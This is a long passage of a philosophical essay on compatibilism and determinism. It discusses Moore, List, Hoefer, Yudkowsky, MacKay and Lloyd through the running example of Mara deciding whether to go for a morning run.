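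Hobart held a similar view. He observed that a man who walks away from a light switch will not turn on the light, but he still can. Opponents answer that the man could not have done so given the wish he had at that moment. Hobart thought they were misapplying the word "could", which he took to describe a person's lasting power, including the power to respond to whichever wish he turns out to have.

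The conditional account gives the wrong answer about some people who cannot choose. Suppose Mara has a severe phobia of dogs and hears one barking in the street. If she chose to go out, she would do so, so by Moore's test she could have gone. But the phobia makes her incapable of choosing to go, and most people would say that she could not have gone. List (2012) makes this objection in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, using the example of a deep psychological obsession.

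List also gives a logical reason to think that "can" does not mean "would succeed if she tried". Suppose that Mara does not try to run, and that if she does not try, she cannot run. It follows that she cannot run, but not that she would fail if she tried. If the two expressions meant the same thing, both conclusions would follow.

A defender of the conditional account can reply to the phobia case by applying the test to choosing as well as acting. On an ordinary morning, Mara would have chosen to get up if a friend had been waiting outside. With the phobia, she would have stayed in bed even then. This distinguishes the two mornings without assuming that either choice was undetermined. Hobart may have wanted something like it, since he excluded "certain morbid states" from the power to choose as one wishes. But the test shows only how Mara responds to different reasons, and an incompatibilist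 wants to know whether she could have chosen to run for the reasons she actually had.

Other compatibilists, including Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, treat abilities as dispositions. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, including in a deterministic world where nobody was ever going to drop it. In the same way, Mara can have the ability to get up while staying in bed. This account improves on the simple conditional because a disposition can be present even when the corresponding conditional is false. A fragile glass packed in foam would not break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile because the foam only masks the disposition. Vihvelin regards free will as a bundle of dispositions that includes choosing in response to reasons, so she can say that a severe phobia removes part of the bundle.

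The main objection here concerns people who have a general ability but cannot use it. List describes a pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She still has the disposition to play it well, just as the packed glass is still fragile, but she can do little in that room to play better. Her general ability seems irrelevant to whether we should blame her for the performance.

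Vihvelin can answer that being able to do something on a particular occasion requires both the disposition and favourable circumstances, with nothing in the way. The pianist fails the second condition, but Mara, who is calm and behind an unlocked door, meets both. An incompatibilist may object that the past and the laws are in Mara's way. But then they would also be in the way of every glass that never breaks, and nobody thinks determinism protects glasses as foam does. I don't expect this to persuade van Inwagen, who can accept what it implies about glasses and deny that the freedom to choose is anything like fragility.

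*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a planning program that starts from its present state and builds a list of states it has found a route to. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it can add Berkeley to the list. It treats its own basic actions as reachable from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search. When the goal appears on the list, the program has a plan. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains do something similar, and that "I could get there" is what it feels like to have found such a route.

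A program of this kind cannot skip straight to the only output it will ever produce. It has to suppose that it takes each action in turn, work out what would follow, and then compare the results. All but one of these suppositions are false, but the program cannot determine which one is true until it has finished. Yudkowsky therefore says both that a man could jump off a cliff and that it is physically impossible that he will. The man could jump in the sense that he would if he wanted to, but his jumping is physically impossible because his brain will never produce that want.

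A reader of the essay objected that, by this reasoning, Mars could be anywhere in its orbit if it wanted to be. The comparison fails because Mars does not search through alternatives, and so has no thoughts of other positions that could influence where it goes. Mara's thought of running is one of the causes of what she does, even on mornings when she rejects it. If it had never occurred to her, she might have stayed in bed without deciding anything.

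The phobia case is harder. Mara may know how to get to the street, and Yudkowsky's "if I wanted" is close to Moore's "if she had chosen to". McCarthy may help here. He notes that people usually discard the obviously bad actions before they compare the rest, and that they sometimes say of a discarded action, "I could do that, but I really can't." If a phobia makes Mara discard going out before she has weighed anything, and would do so however much was at stake, then going out is not an option for her in the narrower sense. On an ordinary morning, she compares running with her other options and rejects it. This explains why the two cases seem so different, even though determinism guarantees that she stays in both.

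### Possible for the atoms and possible for the person

List thinks that conditional and dispositional accounts make compatibilism too easy. He agrees with incompatibilists that free will requires more than one course of action to be possible outright. Determinism implies that only one sequence of events is *physically* possible. To conclude that only one action is possible *for the agent*, we need to assume that whatever is physically impossible is also impossible for the agent, and List rejects this assumption.

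The argument relies on the difference between microstates and macrostates. Suppose a tiny world has four microstates. Mara is in bed in microstates 1 and 2 and out running in 3 and 4. The law is that each microstate leads to the next, and 4 leads back to 1.

| Microstate now | Macrostate now | Next microstate | Next macrostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In bed | 2 | In bed |
| 2 | In bed | 3 | Running |
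| 3 | Running | 4 | Running |
| 4 | Running | 1 | In bed |

This world is deterministic in both directions of time, since each microstate has exactly one successor and one predecessor. But either macrostate, "in bed" or "running", may be followed by itself or by the other, so someone who described the world only in terms of macrostates would need a theory with branches.

Under List's official definition, an action is possible for the agent at a given time if some permitted history matches the actual macrostates up to that time and then includes the action. In the four-state world, this allows only one branching. If Mara has been in bed for two steps in a row, she must have gone from state 1 to state 2, and her next state must be 3. Branching can continue for longer when each macrostate has more microstates, and presumably an enormous number of brain states correspond to "wants to run but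 feels sleepy."

List still has to explain why the coarse description should be the one that matters, and part of his answer is about language. The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that "can" always means "can, in view of something". You can get from London to Paris by plane or train in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of your bank balance. When people ask whether Brutus could have refrained from murdering Caesar, List thinks they mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle.

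The other part of his answer is that we should believe in whatever the best explanations in a scientific field cannot do without. Psychologists and economists explain behaviour by attributing a set of options to people, and adding or removing an option sometimes changes their predictions even if nobody would have chosen it. Explanations in physics do not need options, but they do not need money or beliefs either, and that is not usually a reason to deny that money and beliefs exist.

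### Whether the branching is only ignorance

The obvious objection is that the branches reflect our lack of information. If we knew that Mara was in microstate 1, we would know that she was about to stay in bed. Jesús Zamora put this well in a comment on List's blog post *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. Even a very detailed weather report may leave open whether it will rain tomorrow, but this only means that the report is incomplete, not that the atmosphere can choose between real alternative futures.

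List replies that the complaint merely repeats that the microstates are deterministic, which he never denied. Laplace's intelligence could predict Mara's behaviour from her microstate, but it would also know that the macrostate "in bed" can lead to either result. So the branching does not depend on what anybody knows, and to that extent List is right. His own example, in the Nautilus interview *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will* (2019), is that meteorologists leave out individual molecules because they want to explain large-scale patterns, not because they are ignorant.

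This does not fully establish that Mara is free. She is always in some particular microstate, and if it is microstate 1, she will stay in bed. She would have taken the run that List counts as possible if she had been in microstate 2, but because the laws work in both directions, that would have required a different microscopic past as well. In effect, List keeps the past fixed as a psychologist would describe it and lets its microscopic details vary. He therefore rejects the fixity of the past, though in a much less extravagant way than if he supposed that Mara could undo last night's rain. Anyone who thinks the whole past is fixed, down to the last particle, will say that she could not have run.

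List also replies that there may be no bottom level. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels could alternate between determinism and indeterminism, in which case it would make no sense to ask whether the world was deterministic overall. The example is coherent but does not help much here, because the consequence argument can start from any one level that is deterministic and fixes what people do.

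Coarse descriptions also make it very easy for an action to count as possible. "There is a woman in a room" is consistent with her leaving the room even if somebody has locked the door. List can answer that a good theory of human action would mention the lock. Similarly, when someone buys a lottery ticket, winning may be consistent with everything a psychologist could tell us about them, but they are not able to win in the sense that matters. List notes that his account could be amended to require that the person would also succeed if they tried. This amendment brings back part of Moore's conditional, with a second condition that excludes the phobia.

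He accepts that psychology could prove him wrong. If the best theory of human behaviour turned out to be deterministic in its own terms, people would not have free will as he understands it. He thinks this unlikely, because factors such as genes and upbringing seem only to change the probabilities of different actions. Oddly, though, his view makes Mara's freedom depend on whether the microscopic causes of her choice happen to correspond to psychological categories, even though her choice would be equally determined either way.

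Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, argues that List's own commitments are enough to refute him. He constructs a simple probabilistic model, using only assumptions that List's approach requires, in which determinism at the physical level makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, is more sympathetic to the general strategy. He thinks philosophers underestimate the idea that "possible" changes its meaning with context, partly because they confuse it with the conditional account, but he finds List's agent-level version questionable. Appealing to context may be the better way to defend compatibilism, since it does not depend on whether more than one future is possible at the psychological level, but it leaves open which context matters when we ask whether somebody was free.

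### Thermostats and chess programs

If deciding is a mechanical process, some machines presumably decide. A household thermostat does not, at least by McCarthy's criterion, because it switches on the heating when the room is too cold without comparing what would happen if it did and if it did not. It has a target and feedback, so it probably controls the room's temperature in Dennett's sense, if we count the target as something like a want. A thermostat that predicted the cost and comfort of two heating schedules and selected the better one would meet McCarthy's criterion.

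Most chess programs also meet this condition, because they examine the positions that different moves would lead to. McCarthy contrasts them with programs that look up the right move in a table, such as those Ken Thompson built for endings with five or fewer pieces. Both kinds of program could play the same moves, but only the one that searches would be deciding. The difference lies in how a system works, and its behaviour doesn't always show it. I think this is right, and it fits the fact that the moves in the table were compared earlier, during the long computation needed to fill it in.

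McCarthy doubted that many animals decide. He thought a frog that catches a fly is reacting to what it sees, not comparing the fly with the alternatives. He proposed an experiment for apes in which the ape pulls a lever that knocks a prize off a shelf to the left or right. The prize then bounces off six baffles and lands in front of either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. Suppose an ape practised on half of them and then got the prize on its first attempt at each of the rest. McCarthy thought this would be good evidence that it was following the bounces in its head.

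Practised human actions often fail the test too, because training replaces comparison with an automatic response. McCarthy's criterion is still looser than van Inwagen's. McCarthy counts Greedy John's choice as free, but van Inwagen would not, because John never hesitates over the extra million.

Incompatibilists can object that the chess program decides in McCarthy's sense, yet hardly anyone would call it free or blame it for a bad move. They can conclude that deciding in this sense cannot be what people care about. McCarthy partly agrees, saying that praise and blame require more structure than his simple theory provides. But indeterminism does not seem to be the missing ingredient. If an engineer added a random number generator to choose between moves the program rates as equal, the program's moves would no longer be determined, but it would not seem any closer to being free.

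Ismael's account suggests a better explanation of what the program lacks. The program has no picture of itself as something that will exist next month, and it cannot stop mid-game to consider whether winning is worth the trouble. Mara can ask herself whether she cares too much about fitness, and may end up caring less. List sees no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have free will, and a machine that could revise its aims as Mara does would differ from her much less. But she would be revising her wants in light of other wants, which also have earlier causes.

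## The view that the past does not determine us first

Mara's wants have earlier causes, which have earlier causes of their own. Most compatibilists accept this and argue that she is still in control. Carl Hoefer questions whether it matters that the causes are earlier. If determinism works in both directions of time, the state of the world at 7:00 fixes its state at 6:00 just as firmly as the 6:00 state fixes the 7:00 state, and the laws don't single out the earlier state as the one that fixes the other. In *Freedom from the Inside Out* (2002), he concluded that Mara may start from her own decision and treat the rest of history as something it helps to fix.

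### Starting from the middle

Hoefer traces the problem of free will to a common-sense view of time. In 1908 the philosopher John McTaggart distinguished two ways of ordering events. The A-series sorts them into past, present and future, and an event's place in it changes. Mara's run is future at 6:00, present while she is out and past by lunchtime. The B-series orders events only as earlier or later than one another. That order never changes, so the rain is earlier than the run no matter when anyone mentions it. Dumitrescu's *Freedom vs. Eternalism* says Hoefer thought that people unconsciously rely on the A-series and picture a settled past and an open future. When they learn about determinism, they imagine the past fixing the future but never the present fixing the past.

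Physics gives this picture little support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that fundamental theories do not use the categories of past, present and future. In special relativity, observers moving relative to one another disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and nothing in the theory makes one of them right. Many philosophers take this as a reason to believe in the block universe, in which the rain, Mara's decision and her run are all equally real. On this view, "now" refers to the speaker's position in time, just as "here" refers to the speaker's position in space.

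The tiny world with four microstates, in which each leads to the next and the last leads back to the first, shows what Hoefer makes of this. Part of its history might look like this:

| Time | Microstate | Mara |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | 1 | In bed |
| 6:00 | 2 | In bed |
| 7:00 | 3 | Running |
| 8:00 | 4 | Running |

Anyone who knows the law and one of the microstates can work out all the others, whether they start from the 1 at 5:00 or the 3 at 7:00. People who say that the 5:00 state fixes Mara's run have chosen a starting point that the law does not require. Hoefer thinks she can just as well start from 7:00, when she acts. This is what he means by freedom "from the inside out". She views her action as coming from her own will, and as partly determining what lies before and after it in the block.

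Hoefer denies that Mara can cause past events, although this sounds like a claim that she can. He understands determination as logical entailment, whereas causation runs only from earlier to later. In his 2016 review of *How Physics Makes Us Free*, he says that our actions constrain the past, which must have been such as to lead, under the laws, to what we do.

Hoefer also thinks these constraints are normally far too small to notice. When he types a "t", an enormous number of exact physical states would count as typing it, and the past only has to lead to one of them. The tiny world works the same way over a single hour. Suppose we know only that Mara was in bed at 6:00, so the microstate was 1 or 2. If she runs at 7:00, it was 2, and if she stays in bed, it was 1. Both choices fit everything anyone could have observed at 6:00. Hoefer says he has this kind of freedom, since he can type an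 "s" or a "z" given the same known past.

Hoefer therefore rejects the premise of the consequence argument that the past is not up to us. If Mara had stayed in bed, certain microscopic features of the past would have been different. Philosophers call a statement like this a backtracking counterfactual, because it goes from a later difference to an earlier one. Jenann Ismael also rejects the premise about the laws. She regards the laws of the whole universe as descriptions of everything that happens in it, including what people do, so our actions help to determine what the laws are. Hoefer finds this step unnecessary, because rejecting one premise is enough to block the argument, and he also finds it unclear. In a simple Newtonian world, the laws of motion, gravity and electric charge already produce determinism if nothing enters from outside, and it is hard to see how Mara's choices could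 help to make those laws true.

### What "already determined" means

Yudkowsky also thinks that people misplace determinism in time, but he does not ask them to regard the past as depending on the present. In *Timeless Control* (2008), he objects to saying that the future is "already" determined, because "already" and "before" describe relations between events inside the block universe. The block as a whole does not exist before Mara's choice or last for any length of time.

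He suspects that people imagine a "Determinator", which writes down your 7:00 choice at 6:00 and separately writes down whether a light will be on at 7:02. This is fatalism, not determinism. Suppose someone drops a glass at 7:00 and the water spills a second later. Even if the state of the world at 6:30 entails both events, the water would not have spilled if nobody had dropped the glass.

Yudkowsky adds that nobody can compute the future from the past without also computing something that looks exactly like the present. This is too strong as a general rule, because a formula can give the height of a thrown ball after two seconds without first giving its height after one. But nobody knows of such a shortcut for a brain, and even if one existed, Mara's deliberation would still be among the causes of her run.

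Yudkowsky rejects another common thought, that Mara cannot control the future if she cannot change it. He says that controlling something at a given moment means determining what it is like then. A lamp that is off at 7:00 and on at 7:02 changes between those times, but its state at exactly 7:02 cannot change, because that would require a second kind of time in which 7:02 was first one way and then another. Changing a moment of this second time would require a third, so anyone who thinks that control requires changing a moment will never find any control.

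People can change what *would* happen if no one intervened. A rock rolling down a hill would reach the bottom if left alone, but once somebody stops it, it would stay where it is if left alone. This is probably most of what people mean by changing the future.

Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who rescues three toddlers from a burning orphanage at 6:30. By 7:30 nothing can change the rescue, but it would be absurd to conclude that the rescuer was not free and deserves no credit. If a past decision can be fixed and still free, it is hard to see why a future one could not be.

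This is a good reply to fatalism, but defenders of the consequence argument are not fatalists. Pernu (2017), in *Can Physics Make Us Free?*, makes the same complaint about Ismael, who compares deliberating to leaving footprints in an untouched desert. He says incompatibilists worry that matters outside our control fully determine our decisions. Yudkowsky shows that nothing settled Mara's run without her, but this leaves open whether she could have settled it differently.

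### One road through the block

Some philosophers think the block universe makes the threat to free will worse. Johnson, in *There is no free will in Einstein's universe*, holds that its future is already written. Dumitrescu develops a more careful version of this worry using Joseph Diekemper's distinction between two kinds of fatalism. Logical fatalism starts from truths about the future, and the usual reply is that those truths depend on what people will do. Ontological fatalism starts from the existence of future events themselves.

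In Dumitrescu's example, he decides at 14:00 to bake a cake, and it is ready at 16:00. If the block universe is real, the cake at 16:00 exists as fully as the decision at 14:00. He accepts that the cake does not force him to bake it, since its existence implies only that he did. But he thinks leeway requires a second future after 14:00, in which there is no cake, and the block contains only one future.

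This objection seems to confuse having one actual future with having one possible future. Mara will do only one thing at 7:00 even if the future does not exist yet. A block universe also need not be deterministic. Its laws may permit other blocks that match it exactly until 7:00 and then differ, and an incompatibilist could then say that Mara had leeway. Page, in *Libertarian freedom in an eternalist world?*, is likewise unconvinced that the equal reality of all times rules out even the undetermined choices that libertarians want. Dumitrescu could insist that the alternatives must exist as branches of the actual world, but someone who accepts the block universe has little reason to agree.

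If this is right, the block universe doesn't take away Mara's leeway, but it doesn't give her any either, because the equal reality of all times implies nothing about what she is able to do. Hoefer's case depends more on the two-way laws.

### The distant past

The two-way laws create a separate difficulty. In the tiny world, if Mara had been in bed at 6:00 and stayed there at 7:00, the microstate would have been 1 at 6:00 and 4 at 5:00, so she would have been out running at 5:00. Nobody could have noticed the difference at 6:00, but it would have been obvious at 5:00.

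Hoefer has to assume that this does not normally happen in the real world. The assumption is plausible for close decisions, because so many exact states fit the observable past that some of them presumably lead to each choice. It is less plausible when a choice follows from a firm character trait. Swenson's *Compatibilism and Control over the Past* describes Jim, a proud man who never asks a friend for a favour after a quarrel. Jim quarrelled with Jacob yesterday and has not asked him for anything today. If Jim had asked, perhaps it would have been because they had not quarrelled. But nobody would conclude that Jim's decision today controls whether they quarrelled yesterday.

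Hoefer can reply that some slightly different microscopic past would have led Jim to overcome his pride after the same quarrel. If there is no such past, Jim could have asked only if yesterday's events had been visibly different, and Hoefer's reason for calling the constraints harmless no longer applies. As with List's view, Jim's freedom would depend on how microscopic states happen to be distributed among the observable ones.

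The constraints also extend into the past with no natural stopping point. Mara's run fits some microscopic arrangements of the world in 1900, and her staying in bed fits others. But the run by itself reveals very little about which arrangement was the actual one. Pernu shows that the two-way relation holds only between complete states of the world. In the tiny world, microstate 1 at 5:00 entails that Mara is running at 7:00, but her running at 7:00 doesn't settle whether the 5:00 microstate was 1 or 2.

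So the complete past fixes Mara's action, while her action fixes only a little about the past. Hoefer acknowledges this when he says that our actions determine other events in a very partial way, but it weakens his claim that we may "just as well" start from the action. He can reply that the difference is one of size, since a complete *future* state also entails her action, while her action fixes very little about the exact future. Incompatibilists might then say that Mara has two sets of determiners outside herself, one in the past and one in the future. Pernu imagines such a reply, on which the symmetry proves that nobody has free will. But the states after 7:00 depend partly on what she does, so it would be odd to list them among the things that take her choice away. If the states before 7:00 are a greater threat, the reason must be that she cannot cause them.

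### Causes run only one way

Brennan (2007), in *Free Will in the Block Universe*, suggests that Hoefer may have shown that causation was always the threat. Events before 7:00 cause Mara's decision, not the reverse. If determinism seemed frightening because it ran from the past to the present, causation should be frightening for the same reason, and Hoefer has not explained why it is not.

The beginnings of an answer are in the 2016 review, where Hoefer says that causal relations are not usually deterministic. Sunlight through the curtains may cause Mara to get up without guaranteeing it, since on other mornings she sleeps through it. Only the complete state of the world guarantees that she gets up, and this kind of determination has no direction, because later complete states also determine earlier ones. Causation does have a direction, but it does not normally guarantee her choice.

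An incompatibilist can respond that the causes are sufficient when taken together, since everything within one light-hour of Mara at 6:00 guarantees what she does at 7:00, and all of it comes before her decision. To resist this, Hoefer probably needs Ismael's view of causation. Ismael argues that the basic laws of physics describe how things behave without implying that anything makes anything else happen. Causal claims describe what we could bring about by intervening, as when Mara gets fitter by running. On this view, causation makes her choices effective, so it is strange to regard it as a threat to them. Dumitrescu mentions the more drastic option of eliminating causation, as Bertrand Russell proposed in 1912. That would remove the threat, but it is hard to see how people could still be said to bring about their own actions.

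The 2023 LessWrong post *What is it like to be a compatibilist?* raises the related question of why we do not have equal control over the past and the future if our choices determine both. Hoefer could say that control requires causation. But then the past is outside Mara's control in the most natural sense of the word, and he can no longer reject that premise of the consequence argument so easily. If instead being able to constrain something is enough for control, she controls the arrangement of particles in 1900.

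A better answer is that control also requires being able to aim at a result. Mara can aim at being fitter by May because she knows roughly what running does. She has no idea which microscopic arrangements in 1900 are compatible with her getting up, so she cannot aim at one of them by choosing to run. This agrees with Dennett's definition of control. Hoefer can also still say that the past would have been different if she had stayed in bed, without giving her any useful power over it.

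Swenson describes a case without this ignorance. James knows that one of two complete descriptions of the past and the laws is true. In one, an eccentric billionaire gave a large sum to famine relief yesterday and James is about to raise his hand. In the other, the billionaire gave nothing and James is about to leave his hand down. Raising his hand would be almost no burden to James, but he leaves it down.

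Swenson argues that compatibilists have to treat James as free, since he can deliberate normally and does not know what he will do. James then seems to deserve blame, because he knew that people would get help if and only if he raised his hand. But he cannot deserve blame for failing to secure a donation he had no control over. Swenson thinks we should resolve this conflict by rejecting compatibilism. A compatibilist might reply that James should ignore the donation because raising his hand could not cause it, but Swenson thinks it would be crazy to ignore such information.

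Hoefer's supporters could accept that James has an unusual kind of control over yesterday. His connection to yesterday is large enough to matter and he knows about it, while Mara's connection to 1900 meets neither condition. As Swenson notes, this implies that ordinary people would gain control over the past just by learning enough about it. That is strange, but the knowledge required is so far beyond anything people have that intuitions about the case may not be very reliable. Anyone who finds the implication unacceptable has to make causation part of control, and then faces Brennan's objection again.

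### What explains the choice

Brennan also asks what explains the choice itself. If Mara's decision is the fundamental determiner and everything else follows from it, then either nothing explains it or it happens at random. Hoefer would then face the same luck objection that libertarians face.

Hoefer can reply that a starting point can itself have an explanation. A builder can measure every height in a house from the kitchen floor even though something holds the floor up. Similarly, Mara can treat her decision as given when she thinks about the rest of history, while her wants and beliefs explain why she made it. This is a good reply, but Hobart and Dennett would give the same explanation. Brennan thinks that this makes Hoefer's theory unnecessary, because the traditional compatibilist account already explains her decision. If Hoefer instead said, as Chisholm did, that Mara causes her decision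 directly, the block universe would be unnecessary too.

Brennan is right that the inside-out view does not explain what makes a choice Mara's own. The view applies equally to a sneeze, which is also part of the 7:00 state and constrains the microscopic past. To distinguish her decision from a sneeze, Hoefer has to appeal to reasons, plans and self-control, as other philosophers do.

Defenders of the consequence argument can accept the traditional account of how people act for their own reasons, because their premises concern the past and the laws. Hoefer adds to that account by giving compatibilists a reason to question whether the entire past, down to the last particle, should count as given. In *The metaphysics of freedom*, Bekker (2015) reaches a similar verdict, that Hoefer's theory has problems but that many arguments for incompatibilism depend on an unjustified assumption about asymmetries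 in time.

### Hoefer without the block universe

Hoefer has since given up much of the original picture. In *“Freedom from the Inside Out”: Revisited* (2025), he says that most of the time he no longer believes in the block universe and believes that time passes. He also allows that explanation is not fully symmetrical between past and future. He still thinks that people often act freely and that physics is no real threat to their freedom, and he tries to adapt his main idea to a world in which time passes.

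The idea is weakened less than one might expect, because the complete state of the world at 7:00 can entail its state at 6:00 even if the 6:00 state no longer exists. The entailment depends only on the laws. Dumitrescu had already argued that Hoefer was wrong to blame the A-series as a whole. The combination of a real past and an unreal future is specific to the growing block theory, on which each new moment adds to what exists. Presentists also believe that time passes, but they think that the past is as unreal as the future.

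But Hoefer must give up the claim that no time has priority over any other. If the past explains the present in a way that the future does not, incompatibilists can use this to defend the fixity of the past. They would then be relying on a theory of time and explanation, not on deterministic physics, so his claim that *physics* poses no threat could still be true even if their argument succeeded.

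Others have developed the approach differently. Loewer (2020), in *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, bases his reply to the consequence argument on a new account of counterfactuals, so it does not depend on the block universe. Thyssen and Wenmackers (2020), in *Degrees of freedom*, try to turn Hoefer's theory into a libertarian one. Deterministic laws pick out a single history only when combined with a complete state at some time. If the added conditions are less exact, many possible block universes fit them, and Thyssen and Wenmackers suggest that people's choices help to settle which one is actual. They combine this with List's distinction between levels. But if the world has an exact state at even one moment, that state and the laws allow only one block universe, and a libertarian will want to know how Mara could still have chosen another.

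Hoefer's more modest point is easier to defend. Many people find determinism threatening because they imagine that the past determined their decisions before they could make them, and two-way laws do not support that idea. These laws also leave open whether Mara could have acted in a way that would have required a different past, so incompatibilists need more than physics to show that she could not.

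## The view that determinism makes no difference to someone deciding

Some philosophers think determinism is irrelevant to Mara's decision about whether to run, whatever it implies about her freedom. She can decide without first working out whether running would have required a different past.

Suppose that at 7:00 she becomes convinced that determinism is true. She now believes that the state of the world at 6:00 fixed what she is about to do. But she doesn't know what that state was, and she couldn't calculate its consequences if she did. She remembers last night's rain but not what she does at 7:00, because records exist only of the past. She will find out what she does by deciding. If she lies there waiting for the laws of nature to determine what she does, she stays in bed, which is one of the two options she was considering. Her reasons for and against running are the same as before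 she thought about determinism.

People defend this view in three ways that are easily confused. Some point to our ignorance of the future, which better information could in principle remove. Others argue that people cannot fully predict their own decisions, however much information they have. Followers of Immanuel Kant argue that anyone who deliberates must treat the decision as hers to make, even if someone else could predict it.

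### The lazy argument

Many people suspect the opposite, that if determinism is true there is no point in trying. Ancient philosophers discussed this suspicion as the "lazy argument", and Cicero reports a version of it in *On Fate*. According to this argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless.

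Chrysippus replied that some events are fated together. If Laius is fated to have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor.

Mara could make the same mistake about the race in May. She might think that if she is going to be fit by then, she needn't run this morning, and if she isn't, running would be a waste of effort. Reasoning by cases like this works when nothing she does affects which case she is in. If the organisers have already drawn the starting numbers, for example, she has no reason to run in the hope of getting a better one. But her fitness depends on her running, so even if it is true that she will be fit, it doesn't follow that she would be fit if she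 stayed in bed.

The same reply works if someone asks why Mara should deliberate at all, since her deliberation is one of the causes of what she does. In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) argues that for deliberation to have a point, it requires only that a person have goals, believe she can't reach them without her own efforts, and have an incomplete grasp of the future. A determinist can meet all of these conditions.

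Chrysippus's reply is decisive against the lazy argument, but it doesn't refute van Inwagen, whose consequence argument does not rely on fatalism.

### Predicting one's own decision

Mara in a contrary mood can defeat a predictor who has complete information but must tell her at 6:59 what she will choose. Like Ismael's device, she can do the opposite of any forecast she is given. But the predictor can still be right in private. If he knows he will announce that she will run, he can write "she will stay in bed" on a piece of paper and keep it in his pocket.

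Most people are less contrary than this, but in 1960 the British brain scientist Donald MacKay argued that a similar limit applies to everyone. If Mara came to believe a prediction based on a complete description of her brain, her brain would change and the description would be out of date. The predictor could try to look for a prediction that would be correct if she believed it. "You will run" might be one, because believing it would encourage her to get up. But if she disbelieved it, she would lack that encouragement and might stay in bed, and then she would have been right to disbelieve it. MacKay concluded that there is no prediction of her choice that she would be correct to accept and mistaken to reject. He called this the "logical indeterminacy" of a free choice.

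If MacKay is right, Mara cannot treat her decision as a fact to look up, but there can still be a fact about what she will decide. The note in the predictor's pocket is correct as long as she doesn't read it, even if reading it would have changed her mind. The argument is also weaker for firm decisions. If Mara would run whatever anyone predicted, believing the prediction would change her brain but not her action, so "you will run" would be correct whether or not she believed it.

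Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses computer science to derive a more general limit on prediction. Lloyd models anything that makes decisions as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, which receives a description of a problem and answers yes or no. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever finish running. Lloyd adapts the proof to show that no program can predict, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will reach a decision and what that decision will be.

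This result assumes that deciders may take as long as they like. Real decisions usually have deadlines, as *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes in discussing the proof, and a program can predict every decision that has one. But Lloyd also proves that such a program must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. Suppose that all the deciders have the same time limit, and that silence counts as a no. We can number the deciders and the problems and put the answers in a table, which might begin like this:

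| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

Suppose a program could work out any entry in the table within the time limit. Someone could then build a contrary decider that used the program to find the answers on the diagonal and gave the opposite ones. Here it would answer no, yes, no. It would differ from decider 1 on problem 1, from decider 2 on problem 2, and so on, so it could not be in the table. But the table includes every decider that answers in time, and this one would, because reversing an answer takes hardly any work. This is a contradiction, so there can be no such program.

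Lloyd infers that Mara cannot know what she will decide without in effect going through the whole process of deciding, but the proof doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It rules out a quick method that works for every decision, but many particular decisions may still be easy to predict. Lloyd himself gives the example of a restaurant in Santa Fe where he and his wife had lunch for years. He would study the menu at length, feel that anything was possible, and order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order, and he could presumably have noticed the pattern too.

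Lloyd also proposes a four-question test. Do I make decisions? Do I make them by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate? Can I at least partly model my own behaviour? Can I predict my own decisions? Anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe they have free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself, but a phone's operating system might pass, since it has to run its algorithms to find out what it will decide. The test concerns only the belief in free will. Lloyd says compatibilists can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, and incompatibilists can take them to explain an illusion.

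In a colloquium abstract, Jenann Ismael describes a kind of unpredictability that affects any system representing the world from within, and that does not depend on ignorance or indeterminism. Ismael's *The Open Universe* connects this unpredictability with the sense that the past is fixed and the future open. Scientists usually try to keep their own activity from interfering with what they study. Mara cannot do this when she forecasts her own morning, because her forecast may affect it.

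In *The practical arrow*, Price argues that being part of the world one represents is not enough to explain why people think they can affect the future, because agents differ from mere observers. His point also applies to Mara, who has to decide because what happens next depends on what she does. An observer who never acted could be just as bad as Mara at predicting her own future thoughts, but she could simply wait for them.

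### Deliberating when the answer is known

Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, shows that two popular explanations of why deciders feel free differ on whether Mara could still deliberate about running if she did believe a reliable prediction that she would run. Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan appeal to ignorance, holding that options seem open partly because nothing the decider believes rules them out. David Velleman, James Joyce and Ismael hold that evidence about what someone will decide does not bind the person deciding. On Joyce's and Ismael's version, deciding on something is forming the belief that one decides on it. That belief makes itself true, much as saying "I promise" makes it true that one has promised.

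Fernandes imagines Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Suppose a reliable informant tells her that she will go to bed, and she believes it. On Levi's account, she has nothing left to deliberate about. On the other accounts, she can deliberate as before, because she would be right whichever decision she made.

Fernandes objects that people are not entitled to form a belief just because it would be true once they had formed it. For example, a boy called Carlo always gets the present he expects from Santa, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. He knows from experience that if he believed he was getting a toy bear, he would be right. But before he forms that belief, he has no evidence that he will get a bear rather than something else.

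This is a good objection if decisions are beliefs. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks that deciding and predicting answer different questions. Mara decides to run because she felt good after her last run, which is a reason to run and only indirectly evidence that she will. She could accept her friend's prediction and still want to check whether running was a good idea. If she concluded that it wasn't, she would have a reason to stay in bed, and the prediction might be wrong. But she could not sensibly remain certain that she will run while treating the matter as unsettled.

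### What a deliberator has to take for granted

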